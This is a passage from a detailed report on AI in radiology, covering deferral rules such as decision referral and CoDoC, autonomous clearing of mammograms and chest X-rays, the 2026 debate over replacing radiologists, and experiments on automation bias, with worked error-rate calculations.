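The researchers collected 1,193,197 exams from eight German screening sites. They used six sites to train the network and set the thresholds, and kept the other two for external testing. In the main version, 97% of cancers scored above the lower threshold and 98% of normal exams scored below the upper one. The table gives results at the two external sites.

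| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal exams cleared by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main version | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, clearing the most exams | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, clearing the fewest and warning the most | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The main version of decision referral was better than a radiologist on both measures, even though the AI alone was worse on both. The AI decided only the clearer cases, and its warnings helped catch some cancers that one of the two original readers had missed.

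However, the study counted only cancers that double reading had found, so double reading has a sensitivity of 100% by definition. Missing an interval cancer, which neither reader had found, could not lower the AI's measured sensitivity. The study also compared decision referral with a single reader. At a sensitivity of 89.8%, one radiologist using decision referral would still miss about a tenth of the cancers that the original pair found.

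Leibig and colleagues used only past exams in their test and assumed that the radiologist would accept every normal report and every warning, right or wrong. In real use, the radiologist could overrule both, so the results would depend on how carefully the radiologist checked them. Vara, the Berlin company that employed several of the researchers, funded the study.

### How CoDoC learns when to defer

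Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), a group from Google and DeepMind, developed CoDoC, a method that learns the thresholds from clinicians' past decisions. They describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in July 2023. CoDoC needs only the AI's confidence score for each new scan, so it works with black-box products that report one.

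To train it, a hospital supplies the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis for each of a set of past cases. CoDoC then estimates the clinicians' advantage over the AI at each score $z$. In simplified notation,

$$A(z)=\lambda f_1(z)\big[h_1(z)-a(z)\big]+(1-\lambda)f_0(z)\big[h_0(z)-(1-a(z))\big]$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_0$ measure how common the score is among people with and without the disease. The clinicians correctly identify a share $h_1$ of the diseased patients and $h_0$ of the healthy ones. The term $a$ is 1 if the AI would call the scan positive and 0 if not, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to sensitivity. CoDoC defers when $A(z)$ is above zero. At a score where the AI would call the scan negative, this means the cancers clinicians would catch outweigh the healthy women they would recall. The formula doesn't include the work of reading scans, so any reduction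 in readings is a by-product.

Few patients with cancer have any given score, so the raw estimates are noisy. CoDoC smooths them by also counting each case a little towards neighbouring scores. A simple search for the best thresholds did about as well when there were many cases, but smoothing helped when there were fewer than 1,000.

The British test set included 25,856 women, of whom 414 were diagnosed with breast cancer within 39 months. That long follow-up partly explains why the sensitivities are much lower than in the German study.

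| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to raise sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to raise specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Set to raise specificity, CoDoC cut readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman and recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000. The abstract reports a 25% fall in false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about a fifth. The other setting would recall about 10 more healthy women per 1,000, which still counts as "non-inferior" under the study's margin of five percentage points.

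Deferral doesn't always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial products that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from 23,954 people in Bangladesh. Specificity rose by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three products but did not improve for the two best. Even when the researchers trained CoDoC on the test answers, it gained almost nothing with those two, because radiologists had no useful advantage over them at any range of scores. No deferral rule based on the score could have worked. A hospital could run the same check before buying a deferral system.

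This study was also retrospective, using readings that clinicians made when they were reading every scan. They may read differently when the software has removed the easy ones. If a rule clears two-thirds of mammograms but keeps nearly all the cancers for radiologists to read, cancer becomes about three times as common among the scans they see. Radiologists might look more carefully, or they might recall more women.

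### A prospective trial in Córdoba

The best prospective test of using AI to clear mammograms without a radiologist is the AITIC trial in Spain, which *Nature Medicine* published in March 2026. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) describes the results for 31,301 women. The AI strategy counted exams as normal without a reading if a product called Transpara classed them as low risk. Two radiologists read each of the others with AI support. The CenterWatch registry entry says the plan was to read only exams that scored above 7.

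| | Double reading without AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Radiologists' workload | 100% | 36.4% |

For every 10,000 women, the AI strategy found about 10 more cancers and recalled about 70 more women, 60 of whom did not have cancer. The extra cancers must have come from the third of exams that radiologists still read, where they had AI support and cancers were more common. A hospital that gave its radiologists the same support and still had them read everything might do at least as well, but it wouldn't reduce the number of exams they read.

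Detection and recall rose only with ordinary digital mammography. Both stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from several angles.

According to the trial's abstract, reproduced by cancer.fr, both strategies ran in parallel on the same women. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means that no woman depended on the AI alone, because two radiologists read each mammogram as usual.

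Britain is testing smaller changes. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read every mammogram and the AI could only prompt a further review. The EDITH trial of 700,000 women goes further. According to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026), it is testing at 30 sites whether AI can replace the second reader, with one person still reading each mammogram.

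### What clearing half of all mammograms would miss

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, and lets the AI clear the lowest-scoring half. If one reader reads each exam, this saves 5,000 readings. If that half contains 3% of the cancers, the AI misses 1.8 on average. The programme therefore saves roughly 2,800 readings for each cancer missed, or twice that if two readers read each exam.

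Human readers miss many more. In MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden, ordinary double reading had a sensitivity of 73.8% (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026). At that rate, two radiologists would miss about 16 of the 60 cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of 69.9% to 71.7% for the German programme, at which they would miss 17 or 18.

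Clearing half the exams could raise the number of missed cancers from 16 to about 18, because the two missed in the cleared half would add to those radiologists still miss in the half they read. The total would rise by less if radiologists would have missed those two anyway, and it could fall if they used the time saved to read the other exams better.

When choosing a threshold, a hospital has to look at the risk just below it as well as the average risk of all the exams left unread. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes an earlier study in which leaving the lowest-scoring 60% of exams unread would have missed none of the cancers found at screening. Leaving 70% unread would have missed 0.3% of those cancers, and leaving 80% unread would have missed 2.6%. If there were 60 such cancers among 10,000 women, the unread 80% would contain an average of only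 about 0.2 cancers per 1,000 exams. But the 1,000 exams added by going from 70% to 80% would contain about 1.4 cancers, slightly more than the 1.3 at which a reading was worth its cost in the earlier example.

A much larger Norwegian study was less favourable. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that the lowest-scoring 70% of exams contained 107 (1.8%) of the cancers found at screening, six times the earlier share. Both radiologists had given 12 of these cancers a suspicion score above 2 out of 5, so some of the cancers the AI missed had looked suspicious to people.

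The same 70% of exams contained 34.5% of the interval cancers. Two radiologists had already passed those exams, so leaving them unread would have missed no more of these cancers than ordinary screening did. Still, a low score is much weaker evidence of health than the 1.8% alone would suggest.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses another Norwegian study, of 30,724 tomosynthesis exams. In that study, reading about 70% fewer exams would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

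### Chest X-rays with no radiologist

The best-known product for autonomous reporting is ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit. It issues final reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to radiologists. In March 2022 it received a CE mark, which allows Oxipit to sell it in Europe. MedImaging International's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement* (2022) calls it the first fully autonomous imaging product to have one.

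Oxipit claims that ChestLink can automate 15% to 40% of daily chest X-ray reporting, but independent figures are lower. Morton's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* (2023) describes a Danish study of 1,529 patients in which ChestLink could have cleared up to 28% of the normal X-rays. Normal X-rays are only part of the workload. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British test of ChestLink in which clinicians had called 45% of the X-rays normal (37,048 of 82,761). Clearing 28% of those would remove about an eighth of the workload. That is close to the 11.6% that Radiology Today gives for the Danish outpatients, the group in which ChestLink did best, but the two figures are comparable only if the 11.6% is a share of all the outpatients' X-rays.

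The Danish researchers found no X-rays on which ChestLink had made a major mistake. But if it cleared at most 11.6% of the X-rays, it cleared no more than about 177, which is too few to rule out a rate of one major mistake in every 60 cleared X-rays. The researchers suggested larger prospective tests in which radiologists would still review the automatic reports.

A larger trial of another product did find mistakes. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran Annalise CXR Enterprise in shadow mode at five British hospital sites for a year. Annalise classified 12,422 of 63,083 adult X-rays (20%) as normal. After removing errors made by the software that extracted findings from the reports, experts identified 31 clinically significant misses, mostly subtle or overlapping lesions.

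Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05%, which is 31 misses divided by all 63,083 X-rays. For a hospital that wants to stop reading the X-rays that the AI calls normal, the right denominator is the 12,422 X-rays in that group, which gives a rate of 0.25%, or one in 400. Neither rate counts abnormalities that both the AI and the radiologist missed. The researchers propose moving the X-rays that the AI calls normal down the queue, a much smaller step than leaving them unread.

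Companies can therefore legally sell software in Europe that clears a narrow group of chest X-rays without a radiologist, but a CE mark doesn't show that hospitals use it that way. In the United States, under the FDA's definitions of both triage and detection software, a radiologist still reads the scan. Radiologists also read the scans in all the large tests of autonomous clearing, which used either old exams that had already been read or new ones that radiologists read as usual.

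### Why OOD checks matter most when nobody reads the scan

A radiologist who reads every scan can notice an implant, a strange artefact or the wrong body part even if the software doesn't, but nobody has that chance once the AI clears a scan. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* also notes that a radiologist knows the patient's history, while the AI has only the X-ray.

Decision referral and CoDoC both use the AI's own score to choose which scans a clinician reads. Under such a rule, the Alzheimer's network described earlier would have cleared many of the scans that showed strokes. CoDoC can adapt to new conditions, but only by training on new exams with known diagnoses, which a hospital doesn't have on the day after a scanner upgrade. When the researchers moved a British and American mammography AI to a new American population, its accuracy fell, but CoDoC beat both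 the AI and the radiologists after training on local exams.

Suppose the programme that screens 10,000 women has five mammography machines, and an upgrade to one of them makes the AI's scores for its exams meaningless without changing how many fall below the threshold. The AI then clears a random half of that machine's 2,000 exams, including about six of its 12 cancers. Across the programme, the number of cancers missed because the AI cleared the exam rises from about two to about seven. Staff could not detect the problem from a chart of the share of exams cleared, because that share would not change.

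An audit would also have trouble detecting the increase in missed cancers. If radiologists read a random 500 of the 5,000 cleared exams, they could expect to find at most 0.2 cancers before the upgrade and 0.7 after it. The hospital would do better to have radiologists read every exam from an upgraded machine until the hospital has checked the AI's scores on those exams.

OOD false alarms also do little harm here. A detector that accepts 95% of normal scans would send about 250 of the 5,000 low-scoring exams back to radiologists, reducing the number of readings saved by 5%. Each false alarm only adds an ordinary reading, so a hospital that clears scans automatically can use a much stricter detector, but it still can't rely on the detector to catch every subtle change.

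### The 2026 dispute over removing the reader

On 25 March 2026, Mitchell Katz, chief executive of the 11-hospital system NYC Health + Hospitals, told a panel, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." He added that hospitals would first have to take on the regulations. *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* (Radiology Business) reports that he wanted AI to read scans first, with radiologists checking only the exams it flags. He expected major savings and better access to breast screening. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight margins, called the idea a game-changer.

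David Lubarsky, chief executive of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, told the same panel that his hospitals' AI was better than human beings at finding breast cancer. (Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes that remark to Katz.) He said that for women who aren't at high risk, a negative result is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. That would be far lower than in MASAI, where about 18 women in 10,000 had an interval cancer after double reading. More frequent screening in the United States might explain part of the gap. Or his figure may count only cancers that a radiologist found on the same mammogram, which would leave out those that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

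Radiologists objected strongly. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately cause harm and deaths, and that only someone with no understanding of radiology would propose it. Doctors Council (2026), whose members include doctors in Katz's hospitals, welcomed technology that strengthens physicians' judgement rather than replacing it.

Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, disputed the savings. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports his figures: radiologists' pay is under 1% of a $9.2 billion budget, and the department expects a structural deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. Replacing every radiologist would therefore save less than $92 million a year, before paying for the AI. This argument would hold even if the AI were perfect, but it doesn't answer Scott's concern, because a small hospital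 may need help reading scans regardless of the effect on the county's budget. Brunner also argued that the technology and its infrastructure aren't ready.

Some physicians side with Katz. In *AI Reads First*, Blackstone (2026) objects to radiologists who want AI to do paperwork while people keep reading the scans, because cancers get missed during reading. She cites the MASAI trial, where radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. But every mammogram in that trial was read by at least one radiologist, so it supports using fewer readers and provides little evidence about using none.

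AITIC is closer to what Katz wants, and it gives his case for mammography some support. However, two radiologists still read the exams that weren't low risk, whereas American hospitals usually use one. Katz's case is much weaker for X-rays, which he also mentioned. In the British trial, the AI classified only a fifth of chest X-rays as normal, so radiologists would still have had to read the other four-fifths.

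## Whether clinicians catch the AI's errors

Hospitals that keep a radiologist on every scan do so partly because they expect the radiologist to correct the AI. Radiologists do correct some of its errors, but they accept others, and they replace some correct results with wrong ones. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a head CT shows a bleed, the final error rate is

$$P(\text{AI wrong})\,P(\text{accept}\mid\text{AI wrong}) + P(\text{AI right})\,P(\text{overturn}\mid\text{AI right})$$

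Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of scans, and the radiologist accepts 55% of its wrong results and overturns 3% of its correct ones. The final error rate is then 0.10 × 0.55 + 0.90 × 0.03, or 8.2%. The table shows how this rate changes if one of these numbers changes.

| AI wrong | Wrong results accepted | Correct results overturned | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 3% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 80% | 3% | 10.7% |
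| 10% | 55% | 1% | 6.4% |
| 2% | 55% | 3% | 4.0% |

In the first row, the radiologist corrects 45 errors per 1,000 scans but introduces 27 new ones, so the review cuts the error rate by less than a fifth. A radiologist who accepted more than 73% of the wrong results would do worse than the AI alone. In the last row, the AI is much more accurate but the radiologist behaves the same way, so the final error rate is twice the AI's. As an AI improves, radiologists have to become more selective about overturning it.

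Even a radiologist who is more accurate than the AI can do worse with it than alone. For example, one who would be wrong on 7% of scans alone is wrong more often with the AI in the first row.

The equation gives a missed bleed and a false alarm equal weight. A hospital should therefore apply it separately to patients with and without the disease, especially since radiologists may be better at rejecting a false finding than at noticing one the AI missed.

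### When the suggested category is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, found that even very experienced radiologists usually got the answer wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In the experiment, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

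The last two columns below show the equation applied to the results, assuming that 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the experiment, and then that 10% are.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Error rate, 30% of suggestions wrong | Error rate, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% | 26% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% | 24% |
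| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% | 21% |

By this calculation, the two less experienced groups did worse than the AI's suggestions alone, and the very experienced group did about as well. If only 10% of the suggestions had been wrong, all three groups would have had more than twice the AI's error rate, mostly because they would have rejected correct suggestions.

Strict marking explains some of this. The radiologists' answers counted as correct only if they chose exactly the right category, though being one step away often makes little difference to the patient's care. They could also reject a wrong suggestion and choose a different wrong category, so not all of their errors came from following the AI. A 2026 simulation with trainees, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, uses a narrower definition of automation bias, counting an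 answer only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion.

As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the experiment also didn't compare these results with reading without AI, so it isn't clear how well the radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms on their own. The suggestions came from the researchers rather than a real AI, and the wrong categories a person invents may differ from the mistakes a commercial product makes.

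### False marks on brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on 20 MRI exams. The radiologists read each exam once with a commercial AI product and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On 10 of the exams, the AI had made a real error, marking something harmless, such as a loop in an artery, as an aneurysm.

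The table shows how the radiologists judged those false findings. Each group had three radiologists, so it made 30 judgements with the AI and 30 without it.

| Radiologists' experience | "Certainly no aneurysm", without AI | "Certainly no aneurysm", with AI | Recommended a follow-up MRI, without AI | Recommended a follow-up MRI, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderate | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
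| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

Only the inexperienced group, trainees with at most a year of neuroradiology, changed significantly. They also gained the most from the AI's correct marks. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though this drop could be due to chance. Across all nine radiologists, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97% and specificity stayed at 79%.

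Radiologists may follow up a false mark without believing it. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings because of possible legal consequences, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear about a positive AI result, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it.

The AI had marked something on all 20 exams, so the study didn't test what happens when it marks nothing. Many of the radiologists assumed the developers had tuned the product for high sensitivity, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might miss.

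### Cancers that the AI leaves unmarked

The evidence suggests that experienced readers handle missed findings much less well than false marks.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with commercial software from Lunit. The software had missed a cancer in 14 cases and falsely marked something in another 14.

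On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On the cases with false marks, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, meaning they cleared more of the healthy women when they used AI, so the false marks didn't seem to mislead them.

The scores displayed beside the marks may be the reason. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the software made three marks, two with suspicion scores of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without AI, but only two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured readers. That helps on a normal mammogram, but readers get the same reassurance when the AI gives a cancer a low score.

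The readers may also have become generally less willing to recall women in the second session, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Hall reports that their eye movements changed only on cases where the AI was wrong. This counts against a general change in how they searched the images, but they could still have required stronger evidence before recalling anyone.

On the cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. The researchers interpret this as reduced search effort. But the rate fell by only about 6%, while detection nearly halved, so reduced searching is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Readers may have looked at some of the cancers and then dismissed them.

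An AI can still increase the total number of cancers found. Suppose it marks 90 of 100 cancers, and readers' detection of the other 10 falls from 71% to 39%. Readers then miss about three more cancers, but they make up the loss if the marks raise their detection of the 90 marked cancers by about 4 percentage points. This may be why readers in trials can find more cancers with AI even if they do worse on the ones it misses.

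Another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), provides some evidence of such a gain. Radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, they separated cancers from non-cancers better, as measured by AUROC, and according to DOTmed they spent more time looking at areas that contained lesions. Their average sensitivity and specificity didn't measurably change.

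### When the AI reads first

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied double reading in which the second reader can see the first reader's marks. Five radiologists and a commercial AI each acted as first reader for mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four other radiologists then read every case and could confirm, dismiss or add marks. The researchers chose at random whether the first reader's marks came from the AI or a radiologist, and whether the second readers were told which.

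The published counts are enough to fill in the equation. In 1,760 second readings, each of one breast, the first opinion was wrong 446 times (25%). The second readers accepted 233 of these errors (52%) and overturned 68 of the 1,314 correct opinions (5%), so the final error rate was 17%. The second readers accepted 62% of the first readers' misses and 51% of their false findings, but there were only 52 misses, so the difference could be due to chance.

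These counts combine human and AI first readers. The next table separates them. (The paper's abstract presents two of the final accuracies as first-reader results.)

| | AI read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's sensitivity | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| First reader's specificity | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Final sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Final specificity | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| Final accuracy | 80.8% | 85.0% |

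After adjusting for whether the first opinion was right, Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the opinion came from the AI. The second readers corrected AI errors more efficiently, but the final results were still worse because the AI had produced many more false findings. The researchers had set the AI's threshold to match the human readers' sensitivity. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer false findings but probably more misses.

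The researchers interpret the adjusted result as evidence of greater scrutiny of the AI. Another explanation is that the AI's errors were easier to recognise. The adjustment accounts for whether an opinion is wrong, but not for how obvious the error is. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false marks on large benign calcifications (calcium deposits) but only 21% of those on benign masses.

The evidence that knowing the source matters is stronger, because the researchers randomly assigned whether second readers knew it. Second readers corrected an AI error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the AI had read first and in 13.6% when they didn't. But scrutiny can also lead readers to dismiss correct findings. According to the abstract, second readers dismissed 13 correct AI marks on cancers. The full counts, which also cover human first readers, show 13 dismissed cancers in total. If both figures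 are right, second readers never dismissed a cancer that a human colleague had marked.

Radiologists don't necessarily trust AI more than people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Which radiologists gain from AI

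In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) found no reliable sign that AI helps inexperienced or less accurate radiologists the most. The 140 radiologists in the study assessed chest X-rays for 15 findings. Some improved with AI and others got worse. Neither years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging nor familiarity with AI tools predicted who would gain.

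The radiologists' accuracy without AI didn't predict how much AI helped them either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on the same cases, weaker radiologists appeared to gain more, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases for the two measurements. Using the same cases can mislead because a radiologist who has bad luck on them will look unusually inaccurate without AI and will probably do better on the second attempt, whether or not the AI helps.

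The AI's accuracy on each case was a better predictor of whether it helped radiologists. They improved more when its prediction was close to the truth and tended to get worse when the prediction was far off.

This doesn't contradict the experiments in which inexperienced readers were easier to mislead. Following the AI more often helps a trainee more when it is right and hurts more when it is wrong, and the two effects can cancel out. The trainees in the aneurysm study showed both effects. Also, the participants in Yu and colleagues' study were radiologists with a median of six years' experience, so it provides less evidence about beginners.

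Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a larger group of 227 radiologists, probably including many of the same people. The radiologists saw each chest X-ray on its own, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, but seeing the clinical history did.

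The radiologists hadn't ignored the AI. Their estimates moved towards its predictions, and they improved when it was very confident but got worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues explain this by two mistakes in how the radiologists combined the evidence. In simplified form, a radiologist who weighs the AI's result against their own reading arrives at

$$\text{final odds} = \text{odds from own reading} \times L^{\,w}$$

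Here $L$ is how many times more likely the AI's result is in a patient with the disease than in one without it, and $w$ is the weight the radiologist gives the result. Automation bias means a $w$ above 1. The researchers found a $w$ below 1, which they call automation neglect.

The second mistake was to treat the AI's result as independent evidence, although the AI and the radiologist look at the same image. Suppose the radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI's result has an $L$ of 8. If the AI's evidence were independent, the odds would rise to 2 to 1, or 67%. But if both are responding to the same shadow, the AI's result may only double the odds, to 1 to 2, or 33%. A radiologist who overlooks this shared evidence and uses a $w$ of 0.5 ends up at 41%, which is too high even though they gave the AI too little weight.

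According to the researchers' model, automation neglect alone would only waste some of the AI's benefit, but ignoring the overlap can make radiologists less accurate with the AI than without it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that few cases should go to a radiologist with AI, and that the rest should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its predictions.

That conclusion supports the deferral rules described earlier, but it may depend on this experiment. The AI was a 2019 model that gave only probabilities, and the researchers judged accuracy by the combined opinion of five chest specialists because most chest diseases have no definitive test. With better training or a better display, more cases might benefit from a radiologist working with the AI. The researchers calculate that many more cases would benefit if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

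### From experiments to hospitals

All these experiments differ from routine work, in ways that could make the estimates either too high or too low.

The AI was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's test cases and in about half of the cases in the studies by Kim and Taib. Readers who notice that many errors may become suspicious, whereas a radiologist whose AI has been right for weeks may check it less carefully. But radiologists who use a product every day can also learn its typical mistakes. Taib's readers had limited experience with AI.

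Disease was also far more common than in practice, which makes readers more likely to suspect it. When Sossavi and colleagues reweighted their results to the cancer rate of a screening population, recall was 16.8% even with a human first reader, compared with 5.0% in the Scottish screening service described earlier. Readers who expect cancer in one in three women may search harder after the AI finds nothing than they would in routine screening.

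Finally, the readers knew they were in a study, which might have made them more careful, and that no patient would suffer from a mistake, which might have made them less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the results of both Dratsch and Taib as signals, meaning early evidence that needs confirmation. That seems right. The experiments are good evidence that wrong AI results can mislead radiologists, but a hospital can't expect an accurate forecast from putting the experiments' acceptance rates into the equation.

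### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result

The most obvious remedy is to have the radiologist read the scan and record a conclusion before the AI's result appears. This should help most with findings the AI misses. Taib's readers found 71% of the AI-missed cancers when reading without AI and 39% when reading with it. If reading first preserved all the findings they made without AI, that drop would disappear, though they would still miss the other 29%.

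There is little direct evidence for this remedy. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that readers in the MASAI screening trial looked at each mammogram before seeing the AI's marks. Readers found more cancers with AI, but the trial didn't compare this order with showing the marks from the start, so its results can't be used to tell whether the order helped. In one version of Agarwal's experiment, radiologists also gave their own assessments before seeing the AI's. The researchers found no sign that order affected accuracy, but they were checking their experimental method, not testing a remedy.

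Reading the images before seeing the AI's result also takes time. In the aneurysm study, the radiologists looked at the AI's marks before the original images, and their average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. A full reading first would probably undo most of that time reduction. It also doesn't stop a radiologist from abandoning a correct finding once the AI disagrees. A hospital could require a written reason or a second opinion before anyone removes a finding they recorded before seeing the AI's result.

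Reading without AI might also preserve the skill that radiologists need to catch its errors. The main evidence that this skill can decline comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced Polish endoscopists found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of unassisted procedures before their centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was a before-and-after comparison over only a few months, so other changes could explain the fall, and no comparable result shows a similar decline in radiology.

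### Showing the AI's confidence or its reasons

Uncertain predictions made Agarwal's radiologists less accurate, even though they could see the probabilities and so could have spent more time on the doubtful results. A hospital might therefore do better to hide uncertain predictions than to show them with a probability. The three-zone mammography framework described earlier is a compromise, but the evidence for it is still limited.

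Displaying the AI's confidence can't help if the AI gives a wrong answer high confidence. DOTmed quotes Gommers, a researcher on the study of 150 mammograms, as saying that radiologists seemed to adjust their reading to the AI's level of suspicion. Low scores appeared to reassure them and let them move on faster. This saves time on healthy women, but a cancer with a low score also gets less attention. The same problem could affect green results from the Stanford haemorrhage monitor.

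Explanations are meant to let clinicians judge the AI's reasoning. For chest X-rays, an explanation is often an image highlighting the region the AI relied on. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether such images help clinicians recognise a badly flawed model. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, of whom 226 saw explanations and 231 didn't. They diagnosed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure.

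Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that standard AI predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over working without AI. Systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations didn't prevent this drop.

The failure is striking because the flaw was visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the highlighted regions showed the AI relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Radiologists might have noticed this more often than general hospital staff, so the result may not fully apply to them. But highlighted regions, like the tags in draft reports, do little to help anyone notice a finding the AI has missed.

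*Augmentation or erosion?* adds that many explanations are approximations that software computes after the prediction. Different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same result. A convincing explanation may therefore increase trust without helping clinicians tell right results from wrong ones.

### Warnings and training with planted errors

Telling radiologists how often the AI is wrong is easy but seems to have limited effect. Sossavi's second readers had a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes but still accepted about half of all first-reader errors. Elnaeem cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

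An overall error rate is hard to act on because it doesn't identify which results are wrong. If a radiologist hears that 10% are wrong and overturns 10% at random, they would correct 10 errors per 1,000 scans and introduce 90, raising the error rate from 10% to 18%. People can also reject information because it comes from an algorithm. A multi-society statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, calls this algorithmic aversion and describes it as the opposite of automation bias. A warning that reduces automation bias could increase algorithmic aversion.

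More specific warnings are probably better. The Scottish upgrade described earlier would justify telling readers that the AI was flagging too many women on particular machines. A hospital could also warn radiologists about the subtle haemorrhages that its detector tends to miss.

Training could also include planted errors. Radiologists would read past cases with known diagnoses, some with wrong AI results, and learn after each case whether they had been right to accept or overturn the AI's result. The training would have to include correct results that look doubtful, or radiologists might just learn to overturn results more often.

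Dratsch and Kim did almost the reverse. Dratsch's radiologists began with 10 correct suggestions, and Kim's saw five correct examples, which the researchers chose partly to build trust in the AI. A hospital that introduces a product by showing staff its successes may build their trust in the same way.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the nearest test of training, a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half could consult a language model that gave dangerously wrong suggestions in three of six written cases. They reasoned less accurately than those with an unaltered model, so the course didn't fully protect them. But because every participant had taken it, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. The cases also weren't radiology readings.

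### Recording the first and final decisions

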